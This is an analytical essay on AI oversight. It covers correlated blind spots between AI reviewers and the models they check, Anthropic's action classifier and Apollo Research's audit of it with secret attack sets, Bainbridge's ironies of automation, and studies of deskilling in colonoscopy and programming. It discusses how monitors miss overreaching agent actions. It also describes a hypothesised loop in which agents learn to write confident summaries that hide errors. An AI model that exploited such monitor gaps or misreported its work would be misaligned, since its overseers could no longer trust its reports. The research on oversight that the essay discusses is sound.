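| | Errors both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 4 | 80% |
| Partly correlated misses (correlation 0.5) | 12 | 40% |
| Identical misses | 20 | 0% |

A team that assumes the two reviewers miss errors independently would expect four undetected errors, but could have three or five times as many. Each reviewer detects 80% of errors in every row, so testing them separately wouldn't show how much their misses overlap.

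Adding reviewers helps little if the overlap comes from a shared blind spot. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors involve refunds, which every reviewer overlooks, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the other 90. Each still misses 20 in total. Two reviewers together miss about 11, three miss just over 10, and a hundred would still miss the 10 refund errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) gives evidence of such overlap. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities increased. The models studied are now old, and a team can't tell from similar mistakes on test questions how many bugs its own critic will miss. But the trend is a reason not to assume that better models will solve the problem.

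But the overlap isn't complete. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes proof, it took just over three minutes to find the weaker estimate in work by another OpenAI model. They had told it which lemma worried them, which made the task easier than an open-ended search. The AI audits of the *Annals* statements are less relevant here because they found mistakes made by people, not by AI.

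Human reviewers don't provide a fully independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were even less likely to reject a dangerous command when the classifier had missed it.

Teams can make a reviewer less likely to share the original model's mistakes by giving it different information or a different method. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. Running a test with a refund is even more independent, because the result doesn't depend on how any model understands the code. Using a model from another company may help, but Goel and colleagues' findings suggest that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

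A team can measure the overlap by running both reviewers on real errors that its agent has made and counting the ones that both miss. Errors planted by people are less suitable because they may not be the kind that the agent and its reviewers overlook.

### The work left for people

Someone has to decide what a machine should flag before it can check anything. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the user's current project as trusted. A company has to list its other servers and services, and can change which actions the classifier blocks. Listing too little causes the classifier to block routine work, while listing too much may let harmful actions through. In mathematics, this work consists of writing and checking the formal statement.

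People also have to audit the checker. A random sample of what it approved can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. In the example with 10 dangerous actions out of 10,000, the classifier let through 1.7, so an auditor would have to examine about 6,000 allowed actions on average to find each dangerous one. Testing the checker on known errors takes far less work, but it's only reliable if the developer can't tune the checker to the test.

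Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did an audit of this kind for Anthropic. It shared some artificial attacks so that Anthropic could improve the classifier, and kept others secret for a second test. On the secret set, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. Still, the newly missed attacks show why an audit after each update should include old cases as well as new ones.

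Finally, people have to settle disagreements. When the AI audits found a problem with a theorem from the *Annals*, the researchers had to work out whether the translation or the published paper was at fault, and in 7 of 18 cases it was the paper. A critic can also object without giving a good reason to believe the objection. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that its author, a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's release, and the model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell from that answer whether the proof is wrong unless they know how often the model calls correct proofs wrong.

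Such decisions can take a lot of expert time. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it's correct before releasing it.

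## Whether reviewers keep the skill to review

A physicist who can judge a 1,147-page proof probably learned how by working through many shorter ones. An engineer who notices that a billing function skips refunds may once have made the same mistake. If AI systems take over the proofs and the coding, today's reviewers may get out of practice, and their successors may never learn to review.

### Bainbridge's argument

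This worry is older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial operators who had once controlled a process by hand and now watched a computer do it. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. People keep the rest, which means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.
2. People lose skills that they don't use. An experienced operator changes a setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After enough time spent only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
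3. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. They also build it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
4. Operators who aren't in control know less about the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, just to get a feel for it.
5. People have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. They then need more skill than normal, and they have had less practice.

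Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may require the largest investment in training, because it gives people the fewest chances to practice on the job. She also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

The paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and parts of it don't apply well to code review. An operator may have seconds to steady a process, while a reviewer can take time to look things up. But a reviewer who no longer writes code still gets less practice reasoning about it and knows less about how the current version of the code works.

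Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't verify them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Her remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't feasible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommends teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses.

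### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI use weakens unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on.

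The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common in both groups of patients, endoscopists missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

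The study was observational. Assigning AI by date allows a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI, but every center had already introduced it, so no comparable group of endoscopists continued without it. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using AI from anything else that changed that winter.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and slightly younger patients, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the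 second period.

Even with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. But detection would also be lower both with and without AI if the patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists were rushed.

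The endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. In a later exchange of letters, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones:

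| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Once the researchers accounted for differences between endoscopists, the inexperienced group showed almost no improvement. Before that adjustment, it seemed to have kept over half of its gain, but three of its seven members did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the others, most of whom had higher detection rates, counted for more. AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on but doesn't seem to have taught them much.

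The Norwegian results don't rule out a decline among experienced endoscopists. The confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 23% to about 31%, which is compatible with either a drop or a rise. AI also didn't improve their detection rate while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, ran from 2021 to 2023 at a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, endoscopists with high detection rates improved both with and without AI, while those with low rates neither improved significantly nor declined. On balance, these studies make a large, general loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. They don't show what happens when an AI system does the whole task, as a coding agent does, because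 these endoscopists still examined every patient themselves.

### Learning to program with AI

Beginners may have more to lose than experts, because they might never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomized experiment for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

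The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most for review. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to make a big difference to their scores. Those who had it write or debug most of the code averaged below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people who worked without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious or more knowledgeable from the start. Also, only a few participants used it in each way.

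The quiz came right after the tasks and covered a single library. It doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library, or whether their lower scores meant they would be worse at finding errors in an agent's code. Still, the result is consistent with controlled experiments summarized in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), in which AI help often improved people's immediate performance but left their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how they used it.

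### Where experienced reviewers come from

Junior engineers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs and writing simple features, the tasks companies can most easily give to agents. If companies then hire fewer juniors, they will eventually have fewer experienced engineers to review the agents' work.

The shortage could take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 experienced reviewers and loses 8% of them a year. A new hire needs five years to become a reviewer, and half of new hires leave or change roles before then. The company therefore has to hire 16 juniors a year to replace the 8 reviewers it loses.

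If the company now hires only 8 people a year, the number of reviewers will stay the same for five years, because earlier hires are still completing their training. It will have about 83 reviewers after ten years and 50 in the long run. When managers notice the drop, they will need another five years to train replacements, unless they can hire experienced reviewers from companies that kept training them.

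Now suppose the company keeps hiring 16 juniors a year, but they rely on AI so heavily that only a quarter become competent reviewers instead of half. It ends up with the same shortage. If AI instead helped people learn so well that every hire became a competent reviewer, the company could hire only 8 juniors a year and still get as many reviewers as before.

Wilmers and colleagues found that junior hires made up a falling share of technical recruitment at Anthropic, but that doesn't show how well those juniors are learning. Shen and Tamkin measured learning in an experiment, which didn't cover hiring. Neither study shows that there is already a shortage of people who can review AI work.

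Usage data can't settle whether reviewers keep the skill to review. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that companies can observe how millions of people use their existing skills with AI, but not whether those people are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. A company could fill part of this gap by testing each year how well its junior engineers find known errors in code without AI, and comparing the results with those of earlier groups at the same career stage.

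### Proposals to protect reviewers' skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that current agents actively weaken oversight. They say users have to judge a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations while pursuing their own goal, and the more work users hand over, the less they practice the skills they need to judge it.

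They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, this training could teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make errors harder to notice.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and its claims are unevenly supported. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which detection fell over a session, directly supports the claim about approval fatigue. The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill relies mainly on studies of other kinds of AI use, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

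Mitchell and colleagues want developers to change the agents' design and employers to change how people work with them. Researchers have tested some of their proposals, or close relatives of them, though mostly not on people who review agents:

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's | Forcing people to think first cut over-reliance by a quarter in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment |
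| Ask what assumption an approval rests on | No significant benefit over asking nothing in an experiment with AI-written plans |
| Teach reviewers what errors to expect | Skitka's students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions |
| Require breaks | Helped in Mackworth's experiments with a dial |
| Plant known errors | Frequent targets with feedback improved detection in visual search, but also raised false alarms |
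| Have reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Mitchell and colleagues describe no trial |
| Rotate reviewers, and stop rewarding them for volume | Mitchell and colleagues describe no trial |
| Track whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | New proposal, untested |

The best-supported proposals mainly help reviewers use the skill they already have. Regular work without AI is the most direct way to preserve that skill, but nothing in the table shows how much practice people need.

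Whether practice helps reviewers catch more errors depends on how much skill it preserves. Suppose a reviewer with more work than they can finish spends a tenth of their time writing code without AI, and so reviews 10% fewer items. If their detection rate would otherwise fall by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, practice that prevents the decline lets them catch 12.5% more errors. If it would fall by only a twentieth, to 57%, they would catch more errors by skipping the practice. This calculation leaves out the benefit to people who will need the skill in ten years, so a busy team may well undervalue practice.

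Monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed could leave a pull request open while they do something else. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Employers who plant errors can reduce this risk by revealing the errors afterward, as airports do.

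A common objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions across a long task. That difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users do oversee the agent differently from new ones, though nobody has measured whether they catch more of its mistakes.

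### Do reviewers need an author's skills?

A different reply is that people can lose some of an author's skills and still review well. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study. When AI reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can put less effort into finding them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

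Software development may be changing in a similar way. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do. About 37% described work they previously couldn't do, and 12% described new kinds of work centered on building for agents and directing them. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgment. But the survey relied on developers' own accounts of what they could do and didn't test whether they judged unfamiliar work correctly.

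People already review many things they couldn't have produced. A shop manager who doesn't know Python can see that a program left a refund off a bill, and may notice it sooner than a programmer who doesn't know the shop's rules. A mathematician can check whether nine lines of Lean state the right theorem even if they couldn't prove it.

Being able to do the work unaided also isn't enough to catch an AI's mistakes. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes asking whether a reviewer could still do the job without AI. It also notes that doctoral-level experts answer about 65% of questions correctly on a science test where the leading AI model scores about 94%. Experts who could take that test unaided would still often be wrong when they disagreed with the model.

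*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of silent defects, gives weak support to both sides. More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects, which suggests that an author's skills help in review. But participants improved after feedback on their first few solutions, so reviewing may teach people to review.

To test the reply, researchers could randomly assign junior programmers to spend the same number of hours either writing code without AI or reviewing an agent's code and then learning which errors they had missed. Several months later, both groups would review new code with known silent defects, including kinds that neither had seen in training. If the group that had practiced reviewing found at least as many defects and rejected no more correct code, companies could train reviewers without years of routine coding. If that group did well only on familiar kinds of defects, the result would support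 Bainbridge's view that people need hands-on experience to handle unexpected problems.
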